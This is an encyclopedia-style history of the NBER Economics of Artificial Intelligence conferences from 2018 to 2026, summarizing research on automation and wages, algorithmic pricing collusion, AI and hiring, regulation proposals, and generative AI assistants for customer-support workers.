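# The NBER Economics of Artificial Intelligence conferences, 2018 to 2026

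## How the conference began and what it studied in 2018 and 2019

The Economics of Artificial Intelligence conference is an academic meeting where economists present and criticize research on how artificial intelligence (AI) affects work, firms, markets and public policy. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) first held it in Toronto in September 2017 and has held it almost every year since. The NBER is a private, nonprofit US organization that dates from 1920 and links more than 1,900 academic economists. It says it runs about 150 conferences a year, circulates roughly 1,200 working papers annually and makes no policy recommendations. A working paper is research that its authors share before a journal has reviewed it. Its numbers can change before publication, as happened with one of the best-known results below.

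Three economists at the University of Toronto, Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, organized the first meeting. Catherine Tucker of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology joined them in 2018. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, a private funder of research, and the Creative Destruction Lab, the University of Toronto's program for start-ups, sponsored the first three meetings. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) also lists CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that had supported the 2017 meeting, as a supporter of the 2018 meeting.

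Under the timetable in NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), discussion took up more than half of a regular 45-minute session. The presenter had 20 minutes, a discussant (a researcher who comments on the paper) had 10, and questions from the room took 15. Shorter papers shared a session, with 10 minutes for each presenter and 15 for a single discussant to cover the whole group.

The 2017 meeting worked differently because there was little research to present. The organizers asked 30 leading economists to imagine it was 1995, with the internet about to transform industries, and to "scope out the research agenda for the next 20 years" for AI. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Ruslan Salakhutdinov came to explain what the technology could do. The University of Chicago Press published the proceedings in May 2019. In *Introduction*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb sorted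 the chapters into four themes: AI as a general-purpose technology; growth, jobs and inequality; regulation; and the effect of AI on economics itself. Their own chapter treats machine learning as a fall in the price of prediction, which they define as using available information to fill in missing information. They argue that cheaper prediction replaces human forecasters and raises the value of human judgment about what each outcome is worth. For instance, a university can train an algorithm to forecast applicants' grades, but someone still has to decide how far good grades serve the university's goals.

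A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy can use and that needs complementary inventions and reorganization before it produces large gains. Electric motors are the standard example. They saved some energy, but the larger gain came when owners redesigned their factories around them. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2019) argued that productivity growth was low despite rapid advances in AI mostly because these complements were slow to arrive. Two papers at the 2019 meeting used share prices to look for investment in these complements. According to The Gradient's *The Economics of AI Today*, an attendee's report, Daniel Rock found that firms already employing AI specialists gained market value when Google released TensorFlow, its free software for building machine learning systems. Prasanna Tambe and co-authors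 found that AI-related intangible investment was concentrated in a small group of "superstar" firms. Both results depend on investors' expectations rather than measured gains in output.

By 2018 the meeting had become a conference where researchers presented papers. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists 21 research talks, not counting meal speeches and panels, and the 2019 program also lists 21. Many of the talks were about predictive algorithms and the people who receive their predictions, and no title in either year mentions language models. Bo Cowgill's 2018 paper used criminal cases in Broward County, Florida, where judges saw a defendant's computed risk of reoffending only as low, medium or high. Defendants just above a cutoff between categories were almost identical to those just below it, yet they spent on average ten more days in jail before trial. A 2019 study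 of restaurant inspections in Boston found that a machine learning ranking picked targets better than the inspectors did, but that inspectors often ignored it.

### Tasks, machines and wages

Much of the work on jobs was based on the task-based model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo presented in 2018. A year later, the economist Patrick Francois described it to the conference as the canonical way to think about AI's impact, and Restrepo taught it at a workshop for young scholars the day before the main meeting (NBER, 2019).

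Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a range of tasks that either labor or capital performs. Line the tasks up from oldest to newest, running from N − 1 to N. Machines can do every task up to some point I, and only people can do the tasks beyond it. Better automation moves I upward. The invention of new tasks moves N upward and retires the oldest tasks at the other end. The basic equation is an accounting identity:

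W × L = Y × s

Here W is the wage, L the amount of labor, Y the value of output and s labor's share of that value. The model explains what determines s. In the simplest case, where the elasticity of substitution between tasks equals one, s is N − I, the fraction of tasks that people perform.

Automation then affects labor in two opposite ways. The displacement effect occurs because machines take over tasks from people, and in the model it always lowers labor's share, s. The productivity effect occurs because automation makes production cheaper, which raises Y and with it the demand for people in the remaining tasks. Wages and employment can rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger. New tasks in which people have the advantage over machines raise both Y and s. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the rise in s the reinstatement effect, and they use it to explain why two centuries of mechanization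 have not steadily shrunk the role of human labor in the economy.

In an invented example, output is 1,000 and people perform 60 of 100 equally important tasks. Machines then take over ten of those 60.

| Invented case | Output | Tasks done by people | Wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 1,000 | 60% | 600 |
| Automation with a small productivity gain | 1,050 | 50% | 525 |
| Automation with a large productivity gain | 1,300 | 50% | 650 |
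| Small gain, then ten new tasks for people | 1,100 | 60% | 660 |

After labor loses ten tasks, output would have to reach 1,200 to keep the wage bill at 600. With the amounts of labor and capital fixed, machines would have to do those tasks for about a sixth of what labor costs. Any firm would readily buy machines that are 40 percent cheaper than workers, yet they would raise output by only about 5 percent and cut the wage bill by an eighth. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that workers have more to fear from "so-so" automation, which is just good enough to replace them, than from highly productive machines. Extra investment could reduce the fall in wages, though labor's share would still fall.

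The two economists also applied the model to US industry data. They attributed the slower growth of employment over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. In 2019, David Autor and Anna Salomons studied new tasks by tracking new job titles in census records. Around the middle of the twentieth century, most new titles appeared in middle-paid occupations. More recently, they appeared in either highly skilled technical work or less skilled personal services.

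Timothy Bresnahan, who had helped to develop the idea of general-purpose technologies in the 1990s, objected to the task-based approach at the 2019 meeting and then debated it on a panel with Autor and Restrepo. In Goldfarb's summary on the blog Digitopoly, the task model helps in understanding labor demand but offers little insight into competition between production systems. For example, a bookshop clerk may lose work because customers have moved to an online store, perhaps for its wider choice, even though no machine has taken over the clerk's individual tasks. Bresnahan developed the point in *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Aggregate Growth Prospects* (2021). He argued that the AI systems then earning substantial revenue were interfaces such as voice assistants and engines that match consumers to products, and that neither replaced people task by task. Substitution happened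 between whole systems, and the qualities of the product drove it at least as much as cost.

The model partly addresses Bresnahan's objection. Its version with many industries includes a composition effect, which is the effect on labor when spending moves from labor-intensive industries to capital-intensive ones. But it takes that movement as given, and Bresnahan is interested in why customers move. The stronger case for the model is that it separates technologies that replace people from those that only make them more productive, and that economists can test it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) measured workers' exposure to AI from 2010 to 2023, meaning how far AI could do or speed up each of their tasks. They found that demand for labor later fell in the more exposed tasks. That result is evidence against the claim that nothing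 happens at the task level, but it doesn't answer Bresnahan's question about competing systems.

### Pricing programs that learned to keep prices high

Participants at the 2017 meeting had called collusion between algorithms "economist catnip", an amusing topic unlikely to be of major importance. In 2018, Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello gave the conference a reason to take it more seriously. To economists, firms collude when each avoids undercutting the others because it expects them to retaliate, not merely when prices are high. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it would not catch software that learned to collude without communicating.

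The experiment was a computer simulation. Two firms sell similar products, each with a unit cost of 1, and a separate program sets the price for each firm. In every period a program picks one of 15 prices, knowing only what both firms charged in the period before. There are 225 possible pairs of past prices, and so 3,375 combinations of situation and price. The programs use Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error that keeps a table with one number, Q, for each combination. Q estimates the profit, present and future, from charging that price in that situation. After each period the program updates a single cell:

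new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit this period + δ × best Q in the next situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast new experience overwrites old, and δ, the weight on future profit, is 0.95 in the main version. At first the programs choose prices at random, but over time they increasingly charge the price with the highest Q. They start with no information about demand or the rival, and nobody instructs them to cooperate.

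With these settings, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. When both programs settled on the same price, it was most often 1.78. *Q-Learning to cooperate* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2018), the slides for the Toronto talk, reports an average profit gain of 57.7 percent, on a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 100 is monopoly profit. The journal version, *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), reports 70 to 90 percent. The 2018 average also covered programs that gave less weight to the future, which probably explains part of the difference. In the journal version, the average gain fell from 85 percent with two firms to 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four.

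To find out what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The rival cut its price from 1.78 to about 1.54 in the next period, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lowered the first firm's long-run profit by 3 to 4 percent on average and was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. Programs that could not remember past prices, and so could not retaliate, stayed close to competitive pricing. The researchers concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts.

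The main objection to applying this result to real markets is that the programs take too long to learn. In one typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) calculates that if prices changed about once an hour, a million periods would take 114 years. Firms could train their software in simulation first, but the 2020 paper shows the limits of this approach. When the team matched trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 percent to about 20 percent, then partly recovered as the programs learned again. Faster algorithms weaken the objection somewhat, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* reports that a more advanced class of them reached collusive prices much sooner in some runs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that there is no evidence that Q-learning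 is widespread in commercial pricing, and only later work, including a study of petrol stations, examined real prices.

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question whether the threat of punishment keeps prices high. They rebuilt the simulation with 1,024 pairs of programs and got the same high prices and the same price war after a price cut. But they also got a price war when they forced one program to *raise* its price, which is odd if price wars serve to deter undercutting. They calculated that the best possible way to exploit each trained program would have raised profit by 17.5 percent on average. They interpret this to mean that prices stay high because the programs never learn the profitable deviation. Calvano and colleagues had put their programs' missed profit at only 0.2 percent on average in their main setting, but they used a different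 measure and a different rule for ending the training.

Both teams found that in about nine out of ten pairs, the programs return to the same prices from any starting point. The 2020 paper presents this as robust cooperation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret it as a system that would drift back after any disturbance. The earlier team had anticipated that interpretation and pointed out that after a small cut, prices first fall further, which a simple drift back would not produce. After eight years of scrutiny, the finding of high prices in the simulation looks solid, but the claim that a threat sustains them, which made the result alarming for competition authorities, is much less secure.

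### Proposals for regulating AI

In a 2018 talk, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, compared AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want, to writing contracts that cannot cover every situation. Law and shared culture fill the gaps in human contracts, and she proposed research on building AI systems that could draw on them too.

Hadfield returned in 2019 for an hour-long session on regulation, which also included a field experiment on bias in algorithms. Yong Suk Lee, Benjamin Larsen, Michael Webb and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar opened the session with a survey of, according to its title, "thousands of managers". They showed managers different models of AI regulation and asked how their firms' plans would change. The Gradient reports that general rules covering all uses of AI discouraged adoption more than rules for a single sector did,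 and that small firms faced higher barriers. Managers also expected regulation to increase the need for people to oversee AI and to reduce the need for technical and lower-skilled staff. The laws were hypothetical, and managers would have lost nothing by exaggerating how much a rule would slow adoption. The survey also could not measure any harm the rules might prevent.

Hadfield and Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, had the opposite worry, that government cannot write good rules fast enough. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they proposed that government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and license several private regulators, which may be companies or nonprofits. Firms that build or use AI would buy regulatory services from one of these regulators, which would work out the technical requirements and supervise the firms directly, and government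 would in turn supervise the regulators. Competition for business would give the private regulators a reason to invent cheaper and better methods. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), an update of the proposal, mentions two such methods, risk assessment tools and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

The audience's questions centered on capture, the tendency of regulators to end up serving the industry they oversee. A firm that chooses and pays its own regulator will be tempted to pick a lenient one. Clark and Hadfield answer that private regulators must not compete on how well they meet public goals, and that each must reach the government's targets or lose its license. They accept in *Regulatory Markets* that this threat is believable only if officials have enough technical expertise to judge whether the targets have been met. Goldfarb thought the idea deserved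 further work, but he recorded the same doubt from the discussion, that a government may lose the expertise it needs to check on private regulators if it hands them the daily work of regulation.

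## The online meetings of 2020 and 2021 and the return to Toronto in 2022

Because of the pandemic, the organizers moved the September 2020 conference to Zoom and changed its format. According to NBER's program, authors and discussants began each day with three rounds of small-group meetings, lasting 80 minutes in total. Everyone then came together for introductions, and each paper had about half an hour. The two-day program included 15 papers, on subjects as varied as drug insurance, facial recognition firms in China and tax policies designed by machine learning.

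The 2021 meeting was also on Zoom and also had 15 papers, but the organizers grouped them under seven propositions about what AI will do. According to NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2021), each presenter had 10 minutes, half as long as a regular talk in 2019. Each discussant also had 10 minutes, and the audience had 20 minutes for each group of papers.

| Proposition | Subjects of the papers |
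|---|---|
| AI will reduce the total number of jobs | Automation in France; AI, firms and wages in India |
| From a welfare perspective, AI adoption is too slow | Labor mobility and the adoption of machine learning; what determines AI adoption |
| AI will make financial markets significantly more efficient | Stock analysis by people and machines; automation and corporate finance |
| AI will substantially reduce competition | Firms' choice of prediction methods; product recommendations; the design of pricing algorithms |
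| AI will substantially increase income inequality | Phone data for targeting humanitarian aid; AI training for online sellers |
| AI will substantively change the skills needed in the workplace of the future | Decision-making on the job; what people learn from a program that plays Go |
| AI will benefit larger cities at the expense of smaller cities and rural areas | Immigration and regional specialization; distance from innovation and AI adoption |

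The propositions were prompts for debate, and the papers did not always test them. Joseph Stiglitz and David McKenzie, for example, discussed the proposition on inequality alongside a paper on directing aid to poor people and another on an experiment with two million new sellers on an online marketplace. Neither subject is an obvious case of AI making incomes less equal.

On the first day, participants also had half an hour, including a break, to fill in a survey of economists' views on the future of AI. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia presented the results in a 15-minute slot that afternoon. He doesn't appear to have published them. His web page for the survey, *Economists' Views on the Future of AI*, still has only a notice that preliminary results "will be available soon". The published answers would have shown what specialists expected a year before chatbots came into wide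 use. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* published the views of 69 leading economists, but its survey began only in October 2025.

### AI and job vacancies

In the task-based model, AI can either raise or lower hiring. In 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo presented evidence on which was happening in the United States, in a paper with David Autor and Jonathon Hazell. Firms seldom announce when they start to use AI, so the economists looked for evidence of it in job advertisements. The published version, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues 2022), uses nearly all US online vacancies from 2010 to 2018, which Burning Glass Technologies had collected from about 40,000 websites. The researchers counted a vacancy as an AI vacancy if it listed skills such as machine learning or image recognition. They defined an "establishment" as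 all of one firm's vacancies in one local labor market. They left out the information and business services sectors, where many firms sell AI to others.

They then measured each establishment's exposure from the occupations it was advertising in 2010–12, before most of the growth in AI. Their preferred measure comes from Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, who had asked online workers how relevant nine areas of AI progress were to 52 human abilities. An occupation scores high if it relies on the relevant abilities. For a single establishment, the model gives

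change in non-AI employment = (−1 + (ε × ρ − 1) × π) × exposure

Exposure is the share of the establishment's tasks that AI can take over. The −1 in the bracket is the displacement effect. The rest is the productivity effect, which depends on the cost saving on the automated tasks (π), how much of its savings the establishment passes on through lower prices (ρ) and how strongly customers respond to price (ε). In a hypothetical case where ε is 3, the establishment passes on its savings in full and AI does the tasks 30 percent more cheaply, the productivity effect is 0.6. This is too small to offset the displacement effect, so an establishment with 10 percent exposure cuts employment by 4 percent. The saving would have to exceed 50 percent for employment to rise.

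Acemoglu and colleagues found that displacement was the larger effect. They compared establishments one standard deviation apart in AI exposure, roughly the gap between finance and mining. AI vacancies grew about 16 percent more at the more exposed establishments, while other vacancies grew about 14 percent less. The second difference shrinks to about 5 percent among establishments of the same firm. The timing is also consistent with displacement, since non-AI hiring showed no clear difference from 2010 to 2014 but a large one from 2014 to 2018, when AI vacancies grew rapidly. However, the results depend a good deal on how exposure is measured. A second measure, based on the text of AI patents, gave similar but less stable results, and a third, which rates how suitable tasks are for machine learning, showed no consistent fall in hiring.

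The effect disappeared in data on whole industries and occupations. Employment in more exposed industries grew only 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly from 2010 to 2016, well within the margin of error. The researchers also report no differences in employment or wages across occupations. With the preferred measure, however, pay in more exposed occupations grew 0.17 percentage points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 0.06. The other two measures show no such slowdown, so this may be chance.

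The two sets of results are compatible. Comparing establishments shows only that the more exposed ones hired less, and workers they did not hire may have found jobs elsewhere. AI was also still rare. The researchers roughly calculated that this kind of substitution had lowered non-AI hiring by about 1 percent in finance, where AI vacancies had grown fastest. The industry data stop in 2016, just as the growth in AI was speeding up.

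According to NBER's conference summary, the four economists reported in September 2020 that exposed establishments cut vacancies in occupations at risk from AI and added them in others, so the total hardly changed. By December, *AI and Jobs* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2020) reported that AI reduced hiring in non-AI positions, a finding that was not in the summary. The published version also gives a reason to distrust the earlier split between occupations. An establishment that happened to advertise an unusual number of at-risk jobs in 2010–12 would probably have advertised fewer later, with or without AI.

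### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Calvano and colleagues had shown in a simulation that pricing programs could learn to keep prices high. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) looked for the same effect in a real market. German petrol stations have to report their prices to a public authority, which gave the team a detailed price history for every station in the country. Pricing software based on machine learning became widely available there around 2017. One product, from the Danish company a2i Systems, sets prices using competitors' prices, weather and past sales, and learns from the sales that follow.

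No public record lists the stations that bought such software, so the team inferred adoption from changes in pricing. For each station, they found the week of sharpest change in each of three measures: the number of price changes a day, their average size, and the time the station took to respond to a rival. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the measures shifted abruptly within eight weeks of each other. About 30 percent of stations met this test, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017, just after the software became widely available.

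Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a well-run station may be both more profitable and quicker to buy software. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. A high share suggests that headquarters was promoting the software, which should have little to do with any one manager's skill.

On this basis, adoption raised a station's margin over the wholesale price by 0.7 cents per litre, or about 9 percent. The increase came entirely from stations with a competitor in the same postal code, as those without one saw no significant change. If the software had only improved forecasts of demand or wholesale costs, stations without competitors should have gained too, so the team concluded that the software was weakening competition.

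In areas with exactly two stations, average margins did not change when only one station adopted, but rose by 2.2 cents, or 28 percent, when both did. The conference summary gives slightly higher figures, 12 percent for all stations and nearly 30 percent for these pairs. The rise began only about a year after both stations had adopted. One would expect such a delay if the programs had to learn not to undercut each other, as they did in the simulation.

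Prices could have risen for reasons other than learned collusion. Rival stations may have bought the same product, and a common supplier could weaken competition without any program learning to punish price cuts. The paper also cites theoretical work in which pricing algorithms raise prices without collusion. The size of the effect is uncertain. When the team predicted adoption from local broadband quality rather than from the brand's decisions, the estimated effects were in the same direction but about five times larger. Headquarters may also have changed other pricing practices when it introduced the software. The *Journal of Political Economy* published the study by Assad and colleagues in 2024. The study provides much better evidence than the simulations do that pricing software can raise prices for actual customers, though it can't show what the programs were doing when prices rose.

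### A hiring algorithm that takes chances

Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman presented a paper on how companies choose whom to interview. Most hiring software uses supervised learning, meaning it is trained on past cases whose outcomes the firm already knows. It favors applicants who resemble earlier successful ones, so the firm learns little about anyone else. The researchers built an alternative that treats each interview partly as a way to gather information.

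The data in Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, the latest version of the paper, cover 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Human recruiters rejected 95 percent of applicants on the basis of the résumé, and even so, only about one interview in ten led to a hire. The researchers trained two algorithms on applications from 2016 and 2017 and then let each of them choose among the applicants of 2018 and early 2019. The conventional algorithm ranks people by their predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm adds a bonus:

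score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × exploration bonus

The bonus measures how unusual an applicant is compared with the people whose interview results the algorithm has already seen. If a résumé had only one characteristic, x, the formula would be

bonus = distance of x from the average ÷ √(sum of squared distances in the data so far)

An applicant far from the average gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the algorithm gets results for more people like that. The score is the applicant's predicted chance plus 1.96 times the bonus. Statisticians use the same multiplier for a 95 percent confidence interval, so the score is an optimistic estimate of how good the applicant might be. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 0.30 and a bonus of 0.02, and a second has a predicted chance of 0.25 and a bonus of 0.08, the first scores about 0.34 and the second about 0.41, so the second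 gets the interview.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

About 13 percent of the applicants were Black or Hispanic. The conventional algorithm chose far fewer of them than the recruiters did, and the exploring algorithm chose far more, though it had no diversity target. Even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the algorithms, the exploring one chose more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

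Li and colleagues conclude that a firm need not trade quality for diversity. Their results support this when the exploring algorithm is compared with the recruiters. However, its hiring rate was five percentage points lower than the conventional algorithm's over the 16 months of the test. In theory the exploring algorithm should do better in the long run because it learns more, but the test was too short to show whether it does.

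The hiring rates for the algorithms are also estimates, because the company never used either program. For applicants who were not interviewed, the researchers used the results of similar applicants who were. This would make the algorithms look better than they were if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data do not record. The researchers could check for this because applicants were assigned to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. Applicants who got past a strict recruiter did no better in the end than those who got past a lenient one, which suggests that the recruiters were not seeing weaknesses missing from the data. A remaining weakness is that the study measures an applicant's quality by whether the firm decided to hire them and they accepted, so any bias in the firm's interviews carries over into the measure.

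Another 2020 paper showed how much an algorithm's results depend on what it is trained to predict. Emma Pierson and co-authors trained one on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the severity grade a radiologist would give. According to the NBER's summary, standard grades explained 9 percent of the racial gap in knee pain, while the algorithm's predictions explained 43 percent. Much of the pain that doctors could not explain in underserved patients therefore seems to come from the knee itself.

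### Firms and health care in 2022

The conference returned to Toronto on September 22 and 23, 2022, with a general day and a day on health care. NBER's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2022) lists eight papers for the general day, including an early study of an AI assistant for customer-support workers. A panel discussed two more papers, one of them by Korinek and Megan Juelfs. Theirs was probably the paper on the "(Non-Existent?) Future of Work" that Pethokoukis (2022) describes in *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*.

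James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross opened the day with a historical case. Telephone operators once made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, the company that dominated the US telephone system. Before 1900, inventors had developed mechanical switches that could connect calls without an operator, but AT&T began to install them only in the late 1910s and needed most of the century to finish. Connecting a call was a narrow task, but Feigenbaum and Gross traced the delay to how much of the rest of the company depended on the way operators did it. Customers also needed new telephones with dials. The work of connecting calls by hand grew faster than the number of subscribers, so the switches paid off in big cities long before they did in small towns. The case is a reason not to read exposure measures as forecasts, because an organization may take decades to adapt to a machine that can already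 do a task.

Tania Babina, Anastassia Fedyk, Alex He and James Hodson measured firms' investment in AI by the number of employees with AI skills. They found that firms that invested more also grew faster, mainly by developing new products. Acemoglu and colleagues, however, had found that exposed establishments, those with tasks suited to AI, hired less. They suggest that the methods account for the difference, since they measured exposure, whereas Babina's team measured which firms had adopted AI. Adopters already had more cash, higher markups and larger research budgets, and some would probably have grown quickly anyway. In the vacancy data, too, establishments that hired more AI staff hired more people overall. Exposure explained less than 2 percent of the differences in AI hiring, so the two teams were largely studying different reasons for adopting AI.

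Four years later, a follow-up, *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026), turned from growth to productivity, studying US public companies from 2018 to 2024. Long (2026) reports in *Fact of the Week* that a firm whose share of AI workers grew by one standard deviation more than average had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over the six years, or roughly one extra point a year. Its total factor productivity, which is output relative to all the inputs a firm uses, grew by 7.5 points more.

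The authors attribute the gains to "organization capital", the lasting knowledge a firm builds into its systems and procedures. They classed 58 percent of AI jobs as building it, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. Babina, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, adds that the gains took several years to appear and were largest at firms that started with little organization capital. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson had predicted something similar when they blamed weak productivity growth on slow investment in complements. According to Long, earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and the pandemic do not explain the result. The result is still a correlation among large firms that chose to invest, and sales per worker can also rise because a firm raises its prices.

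The health care day had six papers, most with two discussants and more than an hour each. David Cutler of Harvard presented work with three co-authors from the consulting firm McKinsey, which they later circulated as *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*. They estimated that wider use of existing AI could save 5 to 10 percent of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year, within five years. The figure is a projection from individual uses of AI and assumes that hospitals, doctors and insurers would adopt them far faster than they had before. The paper became a chapter of *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence: Health Care Challenges*, which the four conference organizers edited and the University of Chicago Press published in 2024.

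## The first papers on large language models, 2022 and 2023

At the Toronto meeting on September 22, 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Lindsey Raymond presented the study of an AI assistant for customer-support workers. The assistant ran on a large language model, an AI system that learns from large amounts of text and can write text of its own. In the slides for the talk, *Augmented Intelligence*, Raymond, Brynjolfsson and Li (2022) call the assistant "AI" or "ML" (machine learning). They never call it a language model or generative AI, now the usual term for AI that produces text, images, code or other content. Brynjolfsson and Raymond (2022) had presented a version under the same title that January.

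The three economists later renamed the study *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023). In it, they describe the same kind of company and the same rollout, and they thank Emma Pierson, the discussant in Toronto. By November 2024 they had identified the model as GPT-3, an early OpenAI system. They published the study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025.

### An assistant for customer support

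The company sells business software to small firms in the United States, and most of its support agents work in the Philippines. They answer technical questions in text chats that take about 40 minutes each, most of it spent finding out what is wrong. The assistant suggested replies and links to technical documents on the agent's screen, and the agent could use, edit or ignore them. The assistant's supplier had trained the model further on past chats with known outcomes, giving extra weight to chats by top performers.

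The company could not give everyone the tool at once. It had paid for a limited number of licenses, and two of the supplier's employees ran all the training sessions. Most of the rollout took place in the fall of 2020 and the winter of 2021, often at different times for members of the same team. The researchers could therefore compare agents who had the tool with colleagues who did not have it yet. In words, their equation is

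issues resolved per hour = month effect + agent effect + experience effect + β × access

Access is 1 in the months when an agent has the tool and 0 otherwise. The other terms remove the effects of busy seasons, lasting differences between agents and improvement with time on the job, so β is the gain from the tool. Suppose an agent goes from resolving 2.0 issues an hour to 2.5 after getting the tool, while a similar colleague without it goes from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated gain from the tool is the difference between the two increases, or 0.3 issues an hour.

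The actual estimate was also 0.30 issues an hour, a gain of 15 percent on a base of 1.97. Without the controls for individual agents and their experience, the estimated gain would have been 24 percent, partly because the agents who got the tool were better to begin with. Chats became 8.5 percent shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they solved and their customers' ratings barely changed.

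Less skilled and newer agents gained the most. Agents in the bottom fifth for skill resolved 36 percent more issues an hour, while the top fifth showed no significant change. New agents who had the tool from the start reached 2.5 issues an hour after two months, a level that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach. The most skilled agents solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customer ratings fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that these agents sometimes accepted an adequate reply from the tool instead of taking the time to write a better one.

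They attribute the pattern to the model learning unwritten habits of the best agents, such as when to ask another question before offering a solution, and making them available to everyone. Less skilled agents did start to write more like skilled ones. When software failures interrupted the assistant, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, but only if they had followed its suggestions closely. This suggests that they had learned from it. However, failures were rare, so the estimates are imprecise, and agents who follow suggestions closely may differ from others in ways that also help them learn.

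The results changed considerably between versions. The 2022 slides give the average gain as 0.070 without units. This probably means 7 percent, since the graphs show percentage changes, and is about half the later figure. The 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 14 percent on average and 34 percent for novice and low-skilled agents, compared with 15 and 30 percent in the later text. In 2022, Raymond and colleagues reported that the tool helped more with common problems and that agents were faster without it on unusual ones. The later text instead reports that the tool shortened chats by about 10 percent for the most common problems, 14 percent for moderately rare ones and 11 percent for the rarest. By then the researchers had used a newer language model to sort the chats by topic, which may explain the change.

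Managers chose who got the tool first, and they may have picked agents who were about to improve anyway. The company had run a randomized pilot with about 50 agents in August 2020, which would have avoided this problem, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on the control group. They instead compared the 22 agents who received the tool in the pilot with all those who had not yet received it, and found a similar gain.

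The study also had no data on wages or hiring. If agents resolve 15 percent more issues an hour, the same work takes 13 percent fewer hours. The company could respond by cutting staff or by answering more questions. These responses correspond to the displacement and productivity effects in the task-based model. The study doesn't show which effect is larger.

### Whether the result has held up

The closest later test is *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. AI assistance shortened chats, helped agents identify problems faster, and raised customer ratings. But the researchers found no fall in the number of customers who had to try again, and saw signs that the tool disrupted the best agents' work.

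Agents therefore worked faster with the tools at both companies. There is less evidence that the tools help agents solve more problems, since the share solved barely changed in the first study and repeat attempts did not fall in the second. Both studies also found that top performers gain little from the tools and may do worse in some ways.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite four experiments from 2023, on professional writing, programming, a law exam and management consulting, in which less skilled people also accounted for most of the improvement. They note that in the consulting experiment, using OpenAI's GPT-4 could make work worse on tasks beyond the model's abilities. They also cite a review of more than 100 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. This is compatible with the 15 percent gain in the customer-support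 study, because that study compared agents only with other agents, not with the software working alone.

Other researchers have studied the question outside customer service. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, ran a randomized experiment comparing people with more and less education. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied successive generations of AI coding tools. Both are NBER working papers, not papers from this conference.

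### Scoring jobs for exposure to language models

The one-day 2023 meeting took place on September 22, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, gave a 25-minute keynote before the first paper. NBER lists the Sloan Foundation, Microsoft and Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub among the supporters. The meeting had seven papers, each with the 45 minutes that had been usual before the pandemic. Only one had large language models in its title. The papers' subjects included errors in Zillow's automated house prices, automation and "superstar" firms, privacy, and search suggestions.

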